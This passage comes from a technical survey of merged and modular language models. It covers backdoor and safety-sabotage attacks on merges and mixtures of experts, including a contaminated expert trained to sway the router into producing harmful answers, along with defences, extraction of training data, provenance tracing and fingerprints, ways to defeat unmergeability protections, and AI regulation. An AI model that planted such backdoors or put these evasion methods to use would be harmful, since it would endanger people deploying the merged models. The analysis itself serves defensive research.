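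| AdaMerging, a coefficient for each layer | 85.5 | 37.1 | 85.6 | 40.7 |
| DAM | 85.2 | 35.8 | 85.9 | 36.1 |

Separate clean specialists averaged 24.8% on the same measure of attack success. AdaMerging accounts for most of the improvement over plain averaging, although it was not designed as a defence. DAM lowered the success rate by a further 1.3 points with two contaminated specialists and 4.6 points with four.

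These averages combine very different results for the two backdoors. With two contaminated specialists, DAM reduced the backdoor's success rate on the aerial-image task to 43%, close to the clean specialist's 42%. On the satellite task, the rate was still 86%, compared with 24% for the clean specialist.

Adding a clean specialist for each contaminated task helped more. With these extra models, DAM's average success rate was 24.5% with two contaminated specialists and 27.1% with four. Someone merging public models may therefore benefit more from finding a second, independent source for each skill than from choosing a better defence algorithm.

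DAM also remained effective when Yang and colleagues added BadMerging, with the attack success rate rising by about one point at most. They did not test DAM against Pawlak and colleagues' strengthened attack, which came later.

In Pawlak and colleagues' own defence, the defender trains a model with a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtracts that model's backdoor vector from the merged model. This can weaken an unknown backdoor if the two backdoors' vectors point in similar directions. The defender doesn't need the attacker's data or trigger, or to know which contribution is suspect.

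On ImageNet-100, subtracting the white-square vector cut BadMerging's success rate from 84.0% to 66.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Against the strengthened version of the attack, the rate fell from 99.99% to 99.83%. The method takes little compute, but the paper's claim that it "remains effective" against unknown threats is too strong.

These image experiments cannot show how well the same defences would protect a language model that writes long answers. *Lethe* (2025) divides defences for language models into detection, which checks whether a model has a backdoor, and purification, which changes the model's weights to remove it. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a purification method that collects known backdoor vectors and combines them into prototypes. The method finds the prototype closest to the suspect model and suppresses the matching part of that model's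 weights. Building the collection requires pairs of clean and contaminated models, but the method does not need the suspect model's training data or trigger.

Backdoor defences for merged models have not yet been shown to be reliable. *RogueMerge* (2026) reports that distillation reduced backdoor success in merged language models only from 99.3% to 59.8%, and that limiting the size of weight changes reduced the models' usefulness too much.

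### Contaminated modules behind a router

A router changes how dilution works, because a contaminated module may have little influence on one input and a great deal on another. Kim, Na and colleagues tested this in *MOEVIL*, a 2025 computer security conference paper, by assembling mixtures of experts from four language models with 3 billion weights each, specialized in mathematics, code, reasoning and biomedicine. They then trained the router on examples from all four subjects. The mixture ran two modules for each token.

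Only the mathematics specialist was contaminated. It complied with harmful requests without needing a trigger, so this tested sabotaged safety training, not a backdoor. The next table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that produced an answer that Llama Guard judged harmful.

| | Llama mixture | Qwen mixture |
|---|---|---|
| All specialists clean | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Contaminated, first standard method | 0.8 | 6.2 |
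| Contaminated, second standard method | 51.9 | 35.2 |
| Contaminated to influence the router | 79.4 | 64.0 |

On its own, the contaminated specialist gave harmful answers to at least 96% of the requests in every case. A mixture can almost completely dilute this harm, as with the first method, but an attacker using the last method can largely prevent the dilution without access to the router's training. Adding two more clean specialists to the Llama mixture lowered the rate of harmful answers from 79.4% to 54.6%. Mathematics performance did not reveal the harmful behavior.

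The mathematics specialist complied with nearly every request, so a direct safety test would have shown that it was unsafe. A specialist that behaves unsafely only when it sees a trigger could pass that test, so these results do not show how a mixture would handle a backdoor.

Kim, Na and colleagues also retrained the code specialist to refuse harmful requests and to make the router send it those requests. This reduced the rate of harmful answers in the Llama mixture from 79.4% to 29.8%. Safety training that changed only the router did not fully remove the risk either, particularly when several specialists were contaminated, so they recommend updating the expert modules too. That would be awkward for separate owners, who would have to let someone else change their modules whenever a new module was added.

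No published experiment appears to have tested a FlexOlmo-style system with a deliberately contaminated module. The results above are only a rough guide because FlexOlmo builds its router differently. Each owner supplies a router entry along with the module, which could give an attacker more influence over when the module runs. But FlexOlmo also freezes the shared layers and lets its operator delete a suspect module without retraining the others. Optional router tuning after assembly could strengthen or weaken an attack.

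Researchers have studied poisoned updates in federated learning for longer, including in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). An attacker in federated learning may take part in many rounds and see the current shared model each time. Later training by honest owners can gradually remove a backdoor, but an attacker who is still taking part can restore it. In a one-time merge, the attacker has only one attempt, but a successful backdoor will remain unless further training overwrites it.

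An attacker can also gain influence over a federated average by overstating how much data it holds, and the server may be unable to check the claim. Encrypting the updates can hide private information from the server but also makes a poisoned update harder to notice. Independently trained modules partly avoid this conflict because the operator can inspect and test each one separately. However, access to a complete module lets the operator try to recover the module owner's data.

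### Recovering training text from shared weights

Shi and colleagues tested how much of FlexOlmo's mathematics collection someone could recover from the model. They sampled 10,000 documents and, for each one, gave the model the first 32 tokens and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation had a similarity of 0.9 or more to the original, which allows roughly one edit for every ten characters.

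| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Separate mathematics specialist | 1.6% |
| Control model, deliberately overfitted to a small dataset | 60% |

The public model's 0.1%, about ten documents, shows that some texts are predictable from their openings. Subtracting this baseline leaves about 60 documents for FlexOlmo and 150 for the specialist. These shares are small, but a hospital with a million records would have about 6,000 exposed if FlexOlmo's adjusted rate applied to its data.

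The control shows that the test can detect memorised text. But the test missed 40% of the documents even though the control model had trained on its data 100 times, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that a document is safe. Someone with the weights could also make far more than ten attempts per document. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of extracting the document is about 10% after ten attempts and almost 100% after a thousand.

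Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper bound for their collections. They describe the mathematics collection as the smallest and trained on it three times, which makes memorisation more likely. However, the Reddit collection was so small that its module must have trained on it about five times, which could make extraction easier.

FlexOlmo's lower rate should not reassure an owner much either, because a recipient could delete the other modules and run the mathematics module with only the public one. Testing the separate specialist is not a direct substitute for testing that two-module model, because the specialist's training changed all its weights.

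The test assumes that the attacker knows how a document begins. That may be unrealistic for a private letter but plausible for a medical form with standard opening text. The test counts only close copies of the continuation, so it could miss an answer that reveals a patient's name and diagnosis in different words. It also does not measure whether someone could determine that a particular document was in the training data, even though that fact alone may be sensitive.

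The risks from contributors and recipients can also combine. Pawlak and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues (2025) on a "phishing model" used to steal private information through a merged language model. An owner therefore has reason to be concerned about both the other contributors and the people who will receive the finished model.

### What differential privacy would add and cost

For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any one training document can affect the result. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ by one document. For every possible set S of training results,

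P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including the document can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Unlike an extraction test, this covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The usual training method computes a separate gradient for each document and shortens any gradient longer than a limit, C. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by B, the number of documents in the batch. The limit stops any one document from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

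This makes training slower and usually less accurate. The average gradient has a length of at most C, while the noise has a length of about

σC√d / B

where *d* is the number of trained weights. For a FlexOlmo module with 4.3 billion weights, a batch of 1,000 documents and σ = 1, the noise is about 66 times as long as the largest possible average gradient. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because random noise partly cancels over many steps while the useful changes add up. Still, it shows why private training benefits from very large batches, which require more computation.

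Smaller modules could reduce the noise. With the same settings and a 93-million-weight module, the size of FlexMoRE's rank-64 additions, the noise would be about 10 times the limit. An owner would have to train the small module directly to get this benefit.

The owner also has to decide whether the guarantee covers single documents or each patient's complete record. If it covers single documents with ε = 1, the corresponding factor for a patient with ten documents is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. A hospital should therefore limit the influence of each patient's complete record. This requires more noise or a weaker guarantee, and it makes the module less able to learn details found in only one patient's record.

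In FlexOlmo, the guarantee would also have to cover the router entry and the optional selection of similar public documents, because both use the owner's private data.

Shi and colleagues say that data owners can decide independently whether to use differential privacy, but the main experiments did not use it, so its effect on FlexOlmo's performance is unknown. In *RAPTOR*, Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues (2026) have since studied private training specifically for mixtures of experts. A useful experiment would train the same FlexOlmo module at several values of ε and repeat the benchmarks and the extraction test for each, so that a data owner could see how much performance is lost at each level of protection.

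## Tests of whether a merged model can be traced to its parts

The quickest way to learn a merged model's parents is to read its uploader's description, but public records are often incomplete. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted nearly three million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name a model's parents in a metadata field, but the field is optional and Hugging Face does not verify it. *modelDNA* cites an earlier census, the Model Atlas, which found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. A count of declared merges therefore gives only a minimum for the total number of merged models.

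The records also change from parent to child. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive licences or copyleft licences, the latter of which require people to share their own versions on the same terms. They call this counter-intuitive, since one would expect a parent's restrictions to carry over. Some developers may have had permission or chosen the wrong label, so the drift does not measure how many broke a licence. Descendants' model cards are also shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A merge has several parents, and one bad record among them is enough to leave its licence in doubt.

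### Comparing weights

An investigator with the weights of two models can check whether the models are more alike than unrelated ones. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely the attention weights vary in each layer. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Even a convincing similarity score would not show which model came first, because it is the same in both directions.

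Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, try to reconstruct family trees of models from their weights. They use the distance between two models to decide whether one comes directly from the other, and a statistic that reflects extreme weights to decide which came first. But a tree gives each model only one parent, so it cannot represent a merge.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a third model from the same family, the witness, to infer which of two models is the parent. For each of the two, they measure the cosine of the angle between the change in weights that leads to the other model and the change that leads to the witness. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

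Suppose the base model is at (0, 0) and two specialists are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the base to the two specialists are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first specialist to the base and to the second specialist are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71.

Li and colleagues tested the method and two older ones on 176 language models in 16 families, taking the true relationships from Hugging Face's records. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

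| Method | Which of two models is the parent | Which model started the family |
|---|---|---|
| Witness test, all weight changes | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Witness test, strongest directions only | 93.5 | 100 |
| Overall size of the weights | 76.9 | 18.8 |
| Horwitz and colleagues' method | 74.4 | 18.8 |

The witness test can fail when two specialists have changed in almost the same way, or when the witness has changed far more than the model in question. Three versions of a small Qwen model, all trained on human preferences, had nearly identical task vectors, so none of them worked as a witness for the others.

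Li and colleagues also merged pairs of specialists with TIES and SLERP, using equal weights or a 0.25/0.75 split. With one witness, the method correctly identified the base model as the merged model's parent in about 96% to 97% of cases. It does not identify the specialists that were merged.

The rule can also fail when one of those specialists is the witness. In the example above, an equal merge lies at (0.5, 0.5). With the first specialist as witness, the cosine is 0.71 at the base and 0 at the merge, so an investigator following the rule would conclude that the merge is the base model's parent. When Li and colleagues tested whether they could still identify the family's original model, they removed the merged specialists from the group. They probably excluded the specialists as witnesses in the other test too, since its accuracy would otherwise have been lower. An investigator who doesn't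 know the parents can't exclude them.

### Recovering the recipe

Bin Adil and Aamir try to work out which models went into a merged model, and in what proportions. For a model with 7 billion weights, their tool downloads only 100 to 300 MB instead of the full 15 GB or so. It samples weights from the same positions in every model, so if the merged model is a weighted average of several models, its sample is the same weighted average of their samples.

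Fitting the complete weights would give unstable results, because specialists from one base model are nearly identical. Subtracting the base leaves the task vectors, which are easier to tell apart:

θ(merged) − θ₀ ≈ α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₙτₙ

The tool finds the merge coefficients that minimize the error. It estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for Monarch-7B, a public merge whose developer had published coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. For another merge, whose coefficients varied by layer, the estimates for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

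Accurate coefficients do not prove that a model is a merge, because adding an irrelevant second parent can also reduce the error a little. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require the full mixture to remove at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, since a specialist that is not a merge can reach about 25%. Monarch-7B reached only 22%, partly because its developer had used DARE, which drops changes at random. The tool recovered Monarch-7B's recipe almost exactly but classified the model as ambiguous.

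The method also requires a list of possible parents. The tool correctly identified AlphaMonarch-7B as a descendant of Monarch-7B when Monarch-7B was on the list. When the list included only older ancestors, the tool gave one of them a coefficient of 0.44. This coefficient reflected shared ancestry, but someone could easily mistake it for part of the merge recipe.

In a separate test of ordinary parentage, the tool ranked the correct parent first for all 13 models and made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small enough that the tool could still miss about a fifth of true parents and have a false-match rate of almost 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 3,000 false matches if someone compared one model with every repository on Hugging Face.

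### Comparing outputs

Companies often let users query a model without giving them its weights. For this situation, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the next token that models predict:

1. They give a suspect model and its possible parents the same random prompts, chosen to avoid obvious continuations.
2. They count how often each possible parent produces the same next token as the suspect.
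3. They do the same with control models that are not its ancestors.
4. They name the closest candidate as the parent if it matches the suspect significantly more often than every other model does.

If a candidate matches the suspect on 45% of 3,000 prompts and a control matches it on 40%, the candidate is clearly closer, because the difference is almost four standard errors. A difference between 41% and 40% would be less than one standard error.

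Nikolić and colleagues report that, on two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parents they named were correct and they found 80% to 90% of the true parents. Using more prompts found more parents but also produced more mistakes, because the test began to detect similarities between unrelated models. The results also depended on the choice of controls. With only four chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the parents named in the more varied collection were correct.

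This method identifies at most one parent, so it could not list every part of a merged model. For a merge of specialists, it might identify the base model or the most influential specialist.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, allow for a model having several ancestors. They repeatedly move the closest candidate from a pool into the set of likely ancestors, until no remaining candidate is unusually close. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, they found both in 96% of cases, and the set contained 2.1 models on average.

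Their test cases were chains in which one model was fine-tuned from another, not merges. They say the method guarantees that, given enough prompts, the set contains every true ancestor with a chosen probability. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the significance test limits false alarms among equally distant candidates but not how often it misses a weak relationship. By their analysis, the number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in similarity, so detecting an ancestor with a gap one-tenth as large would take about 100 times as many prompts.

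### Planting a mark before release

A developer can make a model easier to trace by training it to give a secret answer to a secret input, which is technically a harmless backdoor. Anyone who knows the input can later test a suspect model by querying it, without access to the weights.

In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) compared such a fingerprint with a watermark that appears only when the model runs at full numerical precision. They put each in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model and merged it with a mathematics specialist. In merges that kept both models' abilities, the watermark appeared in fewer than half of the tests and the fingerprint in more than half. They concluded that fingerprints survive merging and watermarks do not, but they checked only eight fingerprint inputs.

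*MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) reports a much worse result with the same kind of fingerprint, which nearly disappeared once the marked model made up half of the merge or less. The two studies marked different models in their main experiments, which may explain part of the difference. An ordinary fingerprint is therefore not a dependable way to trace a merge.

Yamabe and colleagues instead train the fingerprint to survive dilution. During training, they repeatedly construct a weakened version of the model,

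θ(weakened) = θ₀ + 0.1(θ(owner) − θ₀)

and adjust the owner's model until the weakened version gives the secret answer. Before this training, they search for an input that already makes the answer more likely, so that they need to change the weights less. The whole process takes less than ten minutes, and the model's scores on ten benchmarks moved by less than half a point on average.

In a merge of three models, a marked mathematics specialist with a coefficient of 0.10 gave the secret answer 93% of the time under task arithmetic and every time under TIES. A marked chat model with the same coefficient did so every time under both methods. None of the seven unmarked models the researchers checked gave the secret answer to the mathematics specialist's input.

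The fingerprint also survived equal merges of up to six models, but it disappeared from a TIES merge when the researchers added a seventh. It survived ordinary fine-tuning and the removal of half the weights, but not the removal of 60%. Distillation would probably remove it, because the student model would not be trained on the secret input. A planted mark also cannot identify a parent model unless its developers added the mark before release.

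### A parent with a tenth of the weight

Suppose someone merges two specialists with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, and their task vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The combined change has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first task vector and only 0.11 with the second, which contributes about 1% of the change's squared length. A test for the closest parent will identify the first specialist but miss the second.

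An investigator who already suspects the second parent has a better chance of detecting it. In about 90% of Li and colleagues' comparisons, two specialists from the same base had a cosine below 0.025, so a cosine of 0.11 would stand out. It would not be proof, since two Gemma models from the same institute had a cosine of 0.58, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways.

If two specialists were merged with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, fitting the coefficients would recover those values exactly, provided nobody had changed the merged weights. But leaving the second parent out of the fit causes an error of only 0.1 times the distance between the specialists, compared with 0.5 times in an equal merge. Later fine-tuning could therefore hide the second parent with a change a fifth as large as an equal merge would require.

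A small coefficient can still have a large effect on behaviour. Cong and colleagues measured how many of 50 forbidden questions were refused, and how many of 50 mathematics problems were solved, by merges of Llama 2's chat model and the mathematics specialist. These merges contained no watermark or fingerprint. The table gives both results as percentages.

| Weight of the chat model | Refusals, plain average | Mathematics, plain average | Refusals, TIES | Mathematics, TIES |
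|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mathematics specialist) | 22 | 52 | 22 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 46 | 60 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 44 | 72 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 78 | 28 | 74 | 42 |
| 1 (chat model) | 78 | 18 | 78 | 18 |

Merging in the chat model at a coefficient of 0.1 nearly tripled refusals with TIES but did not increase them with plain averaging. TIES averages only the changes that survive trimming and have the elected sign. Where only the chat model's change remains, it can stay close to full strength despite the nominal coefficient of 0.1. Small shares can also matter in plain merges, as Pawlak and colleagues showed with backdoors at the same coefficient.

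MergePrint covers this case only for parents that carry its mark. Other tests infer parentage without a mark. In one of them, by Bin Adil and Aamir, the smallest share of a whole model recovered was 0.30. Some individual layers in their other merge had much smaller shares, but the estimated shares for the attention layers were off by up to 0.048, a large error for a share of 0.1.

Repeated merging makes small coefficients common. If a model is averaged equally with a new one three times in a row, its coefficient falls to 0.125. A useful test would cover coefficients from 0.3 down to 0.05, with and without further fine-tuning, and leave some of the true parents off the candidate list.

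### What removing a part removes

The owner of a contribution may want it removed once it has been traced. How much of it a developer can remove depends on which weights were trained on the owner's data.

FlexOlmo's shared layers stay frozen, so deleting a module and its router entry removes every weight trained on that owner's private data. However, router tuning can leave an indirect influence in the other router entries. Restoring the untuned entries would remove this influence, if the developer kept them.

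Deleting a module from BAR leaves more of that module's influence in the model, because BAR averages some of the shared layers across its specialists. Suppose that training one of four specialists raised a shared weight by 0.04 and the other three left it unchanged. The averaged weight would be 0.01 higher, and would stay higher after the module was deleted. To remove what remains, the developer would have to average the other three specialists' shared layers again, then retrain the router without the deleted specialist's examples.

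A plain merge has no separate module to delete, but a developer who kept the specialist's exact task vector and knows its coefficient can remove the specialist's contribution by subtracting the coefficient times the vector. If the coefficient is only an estimate, the subtraction may leave a trace. For example, if the true value is 0.36 and the developer subtracts 0.371 times the task vector, as the Monarch-7B estimate would suggest, the result still contains −0.011 times that vector, which is 3% of the original contribution in size.

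Subtracting a specialist's task vector from a TIES merge can give the wrong result even with perfect records. In the earlier four-weight example, the trimmed task vectors were (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0) for specialist A and (−0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) for specialist B, and the merge was (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0). Subtracting A's trimmed vector leaves (0, 0.6, 0, 0), but without A the first value would have been −0.4. TIES had discarded B's change to that weight because A's was larger and had the opposite sign, and subtraction does not restore it.

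With DARE, the developer must also know which changes the method dropped at random. Training after the merge is even harder to undo. Cohere trained Command A further after merging its specialists, so subtracting one of them now would leave behind later changes that depended on it. The cleanest solution is to keep every specialist, merge again without the unwanted one, and repeat any later training.

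### Making models hard to merge

Some developers would rather prevent unauthorised merging than detect it afterwards. *Model Unmerging* (2025) distinguishes between these aims and concentrates on prevention. The usual way to prevent merging is to change a model's weights so that they become incompatible with those of related models but still produce the same outputs.

For example, suppose a specialist's attention layer has a query weight of 2.1 and a key weight of 3, giving a product of 6.3. If its developer multiplies the query weight by 10 and divides the key weight by 10, the new weights, 21 and 0.3, still have a product of 6.3. But averaging them with another specialist's weights of 2 and 3 gives 11.5 and 1.65, with a product of about 19, so the merged layer would behave very differently from either specialist's.

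*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes two methods of this kind, PaRaMS and MergeLock, which apply coupled transformations to the attention layers. Both methods need all of a model's weights, so they don't work for developers who release only a LoRA adapter. The paper proposes building the protection into the fine-tuned update during training instead, so that it works for both adapters and complete models.

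Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, also retrain the model, spreading the information needed for a task more evenly across its layers. They report that their method, MergeGuard, lowers a merged model's accuracy by up to 90% while reducing the protected model's performance by less than 1.5%. They tested it on an image model and on versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The 90% figure is the best case, so developers cannot tell from it how much protection to usually expect.

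A protection that makes merging fail with standard tools may not stop someone who tries to undo it. In the example above, an attacker could divide the protected query weight, 21, by the public base model's weight, 2, and estimate a scaling factor of about 10.5. Reversing that scaling gives weights of 2 and 3.15, which are again close to the other specialist's. Averaging the two models then gives weights whose product is 6.15. Real layers use matrices, but an attacker could estimate a matrix transformation from the base model in a similar way if fine-tuning had changed the weights only slightly. Methods like Ainsworth and colleagues' could reverse a simple reordering of hidden units.

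Protection trained into the weights may be harder to reverse, but an attacker could still use the model in an ensemble or distil its outputs into another model.

Someone who has merged a model without permission could also reorder or rotate its weights to hide where they came from. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that this defeats three of the four kinds of evidence their tool uses. The fourth, based on the strength of the main directions in each layer, is meant to withstand it.

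## Laws, documentation and evaluation of assembled models

Someone who merges two public models may have trained neither of them and seen none of their training data. Laws on AI models are mostly written for a single developer who trains a model and then releases it. The European Union, California and New York use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, to decide which developers have duties, but merging takes almost no compute.

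### Who is the provider in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission enforces these duties and explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

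As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. For a dense language model with *P* weights and *D* training tokens, the compute is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The stronger of the two public models used for FlexOlmo has 7 billion weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.7 × 10²³ operations, so it passes the test.

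The guidelines mention merging in two places, first for a provider that merges its own models. The Commission acknowledges that merging, distillation and similar techniques make it hard to tell one model from another, and it treats everything a provider does after the large pretraining run as development of the same model. By this reasoning, Cohere's twelve specialists were stages in the development of Command A and would not need separate documentation.

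Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the Act classes the original as a model with systemic risk.

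The next table applies the criterion to the 7-billion-weight model.

| | Operations | Share of the base model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 1.7 × 10²³ | 100% |
| One-third criterion | 5.6 × 10²² | 33% |
| Training one specialist on 50 billion more tokens | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1.25% |
| Averaging two specialists | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | less than one ten-trillionth |

Averaging takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, about as much computation as the model uses to process a single token. Even a search that tested 10,000 candidate merges on a million tokens each would use only about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, 1/400 of the number needed to meet the criterion. A merge would therefore barely count under a test based on the modifier's own compute, even if it greatly changed the model's behaviour.

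The compute figure is only indicative, so a merge that removed a model's refusals could still count as a significant change. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. Someone who merges public models can reasonably expect not to count as a provider, although the guidelines allow the Commission to decide otherwise. The rules may not apply to hobbyists, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

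### Whether the components' compute counts

The second mention of merging concerns general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For a merged model, the European Commission includes in this total "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". This most naturally means that the training compute of every component counts.

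The guidelines do not explain how to count pretraining that the components share. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations and two specialists took another 10²³ each. Counting the base once gives 6.2 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, while counting it once per specialist gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, above it. Counting it once makes more sense, because the developer performed those operations only once.

Developers who distill models need not count the compute that trained the teachers. If two developers combined the same five specialists, one by merging and the other by distilling, only the first would have to count the specialists' training compute. The second would still have to count the compute used to train the student and to generate any private text for it.

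The guidelines do not settle whether components count toward the one-third criterion. In FlexOlmo, pretraining the original public model on a trillion tokens took about 4.2 × 10²² operations. Training one added module took about 2.7 × 10²¹, allowing for the frozen weights, or 6% as much. Each of the seven simulated owners is therefore far below a third, but their modules together reach about 45%. The whole system took about 6.1 × 10²² operations, which is less than 10²³, so FlexOlmo would probably not qualify as a general-purpose model. In a larger system with similar proportions, whether components count could determine whether anyone is responsible for it as a modifier.

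The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that such a large modification will have used a significant amount of data. This supports counting the compute used to train the specialists, since a merge brings in what they learned from their data. But the person who merges public checkpoints did not use that compute and may be unable to find out how much was used. The criterion also compares a modification with one original model, whereas a merge has several parents.

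A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. That works well for fine-tuning, but merging uses no training data of its own, so the required summary would either be empty or describe the specialists' data, which the person merging them may never have seen.

When several organisations develop a model together, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium may be the provider. If seven hospitals trained modules and a university assembled and released them, the university would probably be responsible for the whole system. A platform such as Hugging Face does not become the provider by hosting a model that someone else developed and uploaded.

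### Changes in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but none of the changes appears to affect who is responsible for a merged model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and border control, to December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products to August 2028. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

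The publicly known early enforcement concerns much larger developers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. He also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute. For a merged model, that would mean checking every component.

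Draft guidelines on high-risk uses take an approach that would suit assembled models better. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission would assess several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. The draft covers only the classification of high-risk systems and does not extend this principle to models assembled from separately trained weights.

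### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to much larger models. Both define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That threshold is about 600 times the training compute of the 7-billion-weight example. Cohere's 111-billion-weight Command A would have needed about 150 trillion training tokens to reach it.

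*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an archive copy of the law, and *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) define frontier models in almost identical terms. Both count the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A model made by merging specialists of a frontier model would therefore still be a frontier model. It is less clear whether the specialists' own training counts if other people did it, because the definitions refer to one developer modifying one earlier model.

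A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use the threshold amount of compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. Averaging weights changes the model, which goes further than any of these activities, but it involves no such training and takes too little compute to fit the definition comfortably. A merged frontier model might therefore have no frontier developer responsible for the new version.

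| Rule | Threshold in operations | Does the components' training count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: modifier becomes a provider | One third of the original model's compute | Not settled |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Yes |
| California and New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ | The original run and the developer's own changes count; specialists trained by others are unclear |

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York will start enforcing its law in January 2027, and the amendment reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's law, with the first recommendation due by January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Merging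 makes both harder, because a specialist model's developer cannot know who will later merge it or with which other models.

### 128 configurations from seven modules

The person responsible for an assembled model still has to decide what to test. FlexOlmo has seven optional modules in addition to the public one. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible configurations. If every optional module also came in an old and a new version, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187. A plain merge has no limit on the number of possible models, because merge coefficients can take any value. Varying just two coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 121 models.

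Testing specialists separately is not enough to predict how the assembled model will behave. Specialists that work well alone can collapse when merged, and Lee and colleagues' pre-merge interference score misses some of these cases. Safety also depends on which modules are included. BAR complied with many more harmful requests without its safety module, so the full system's safety score would no longer apply if someone removed that module to save memory.

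Developers usually publish such results in a system card, a document about a model's intended uses, tests and risks. Under both US laws, a system card can serve as the transparency report that a frontier developer must publish with each new model. The report must cover items such as intended uses and supported languages, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither law lists the tested configuration among the required contents.

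EU providers must document each model they place on the market. The Commission interprets "model" broadly, which suggests that one set of documents could cover a whole package of modules. A user who then deletes a module modifies the model without using any training compute, so probably nobody has to document what remains. A model card would be much more useful if, for each test, it listed the exact modules, the router version, the number of active modules and any merge coefficients used.

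Testing all 128 configurations with 400 fixed requests would require 51,200 answers. That is manageable for an automated test but not for human testers or long adaptive attacks. A cheaper plan would test:

- the public model alone
- the public model with each module (7 configurations) and each pair of modules (21)
- the complete system, and the system with each module removed in turn (8)

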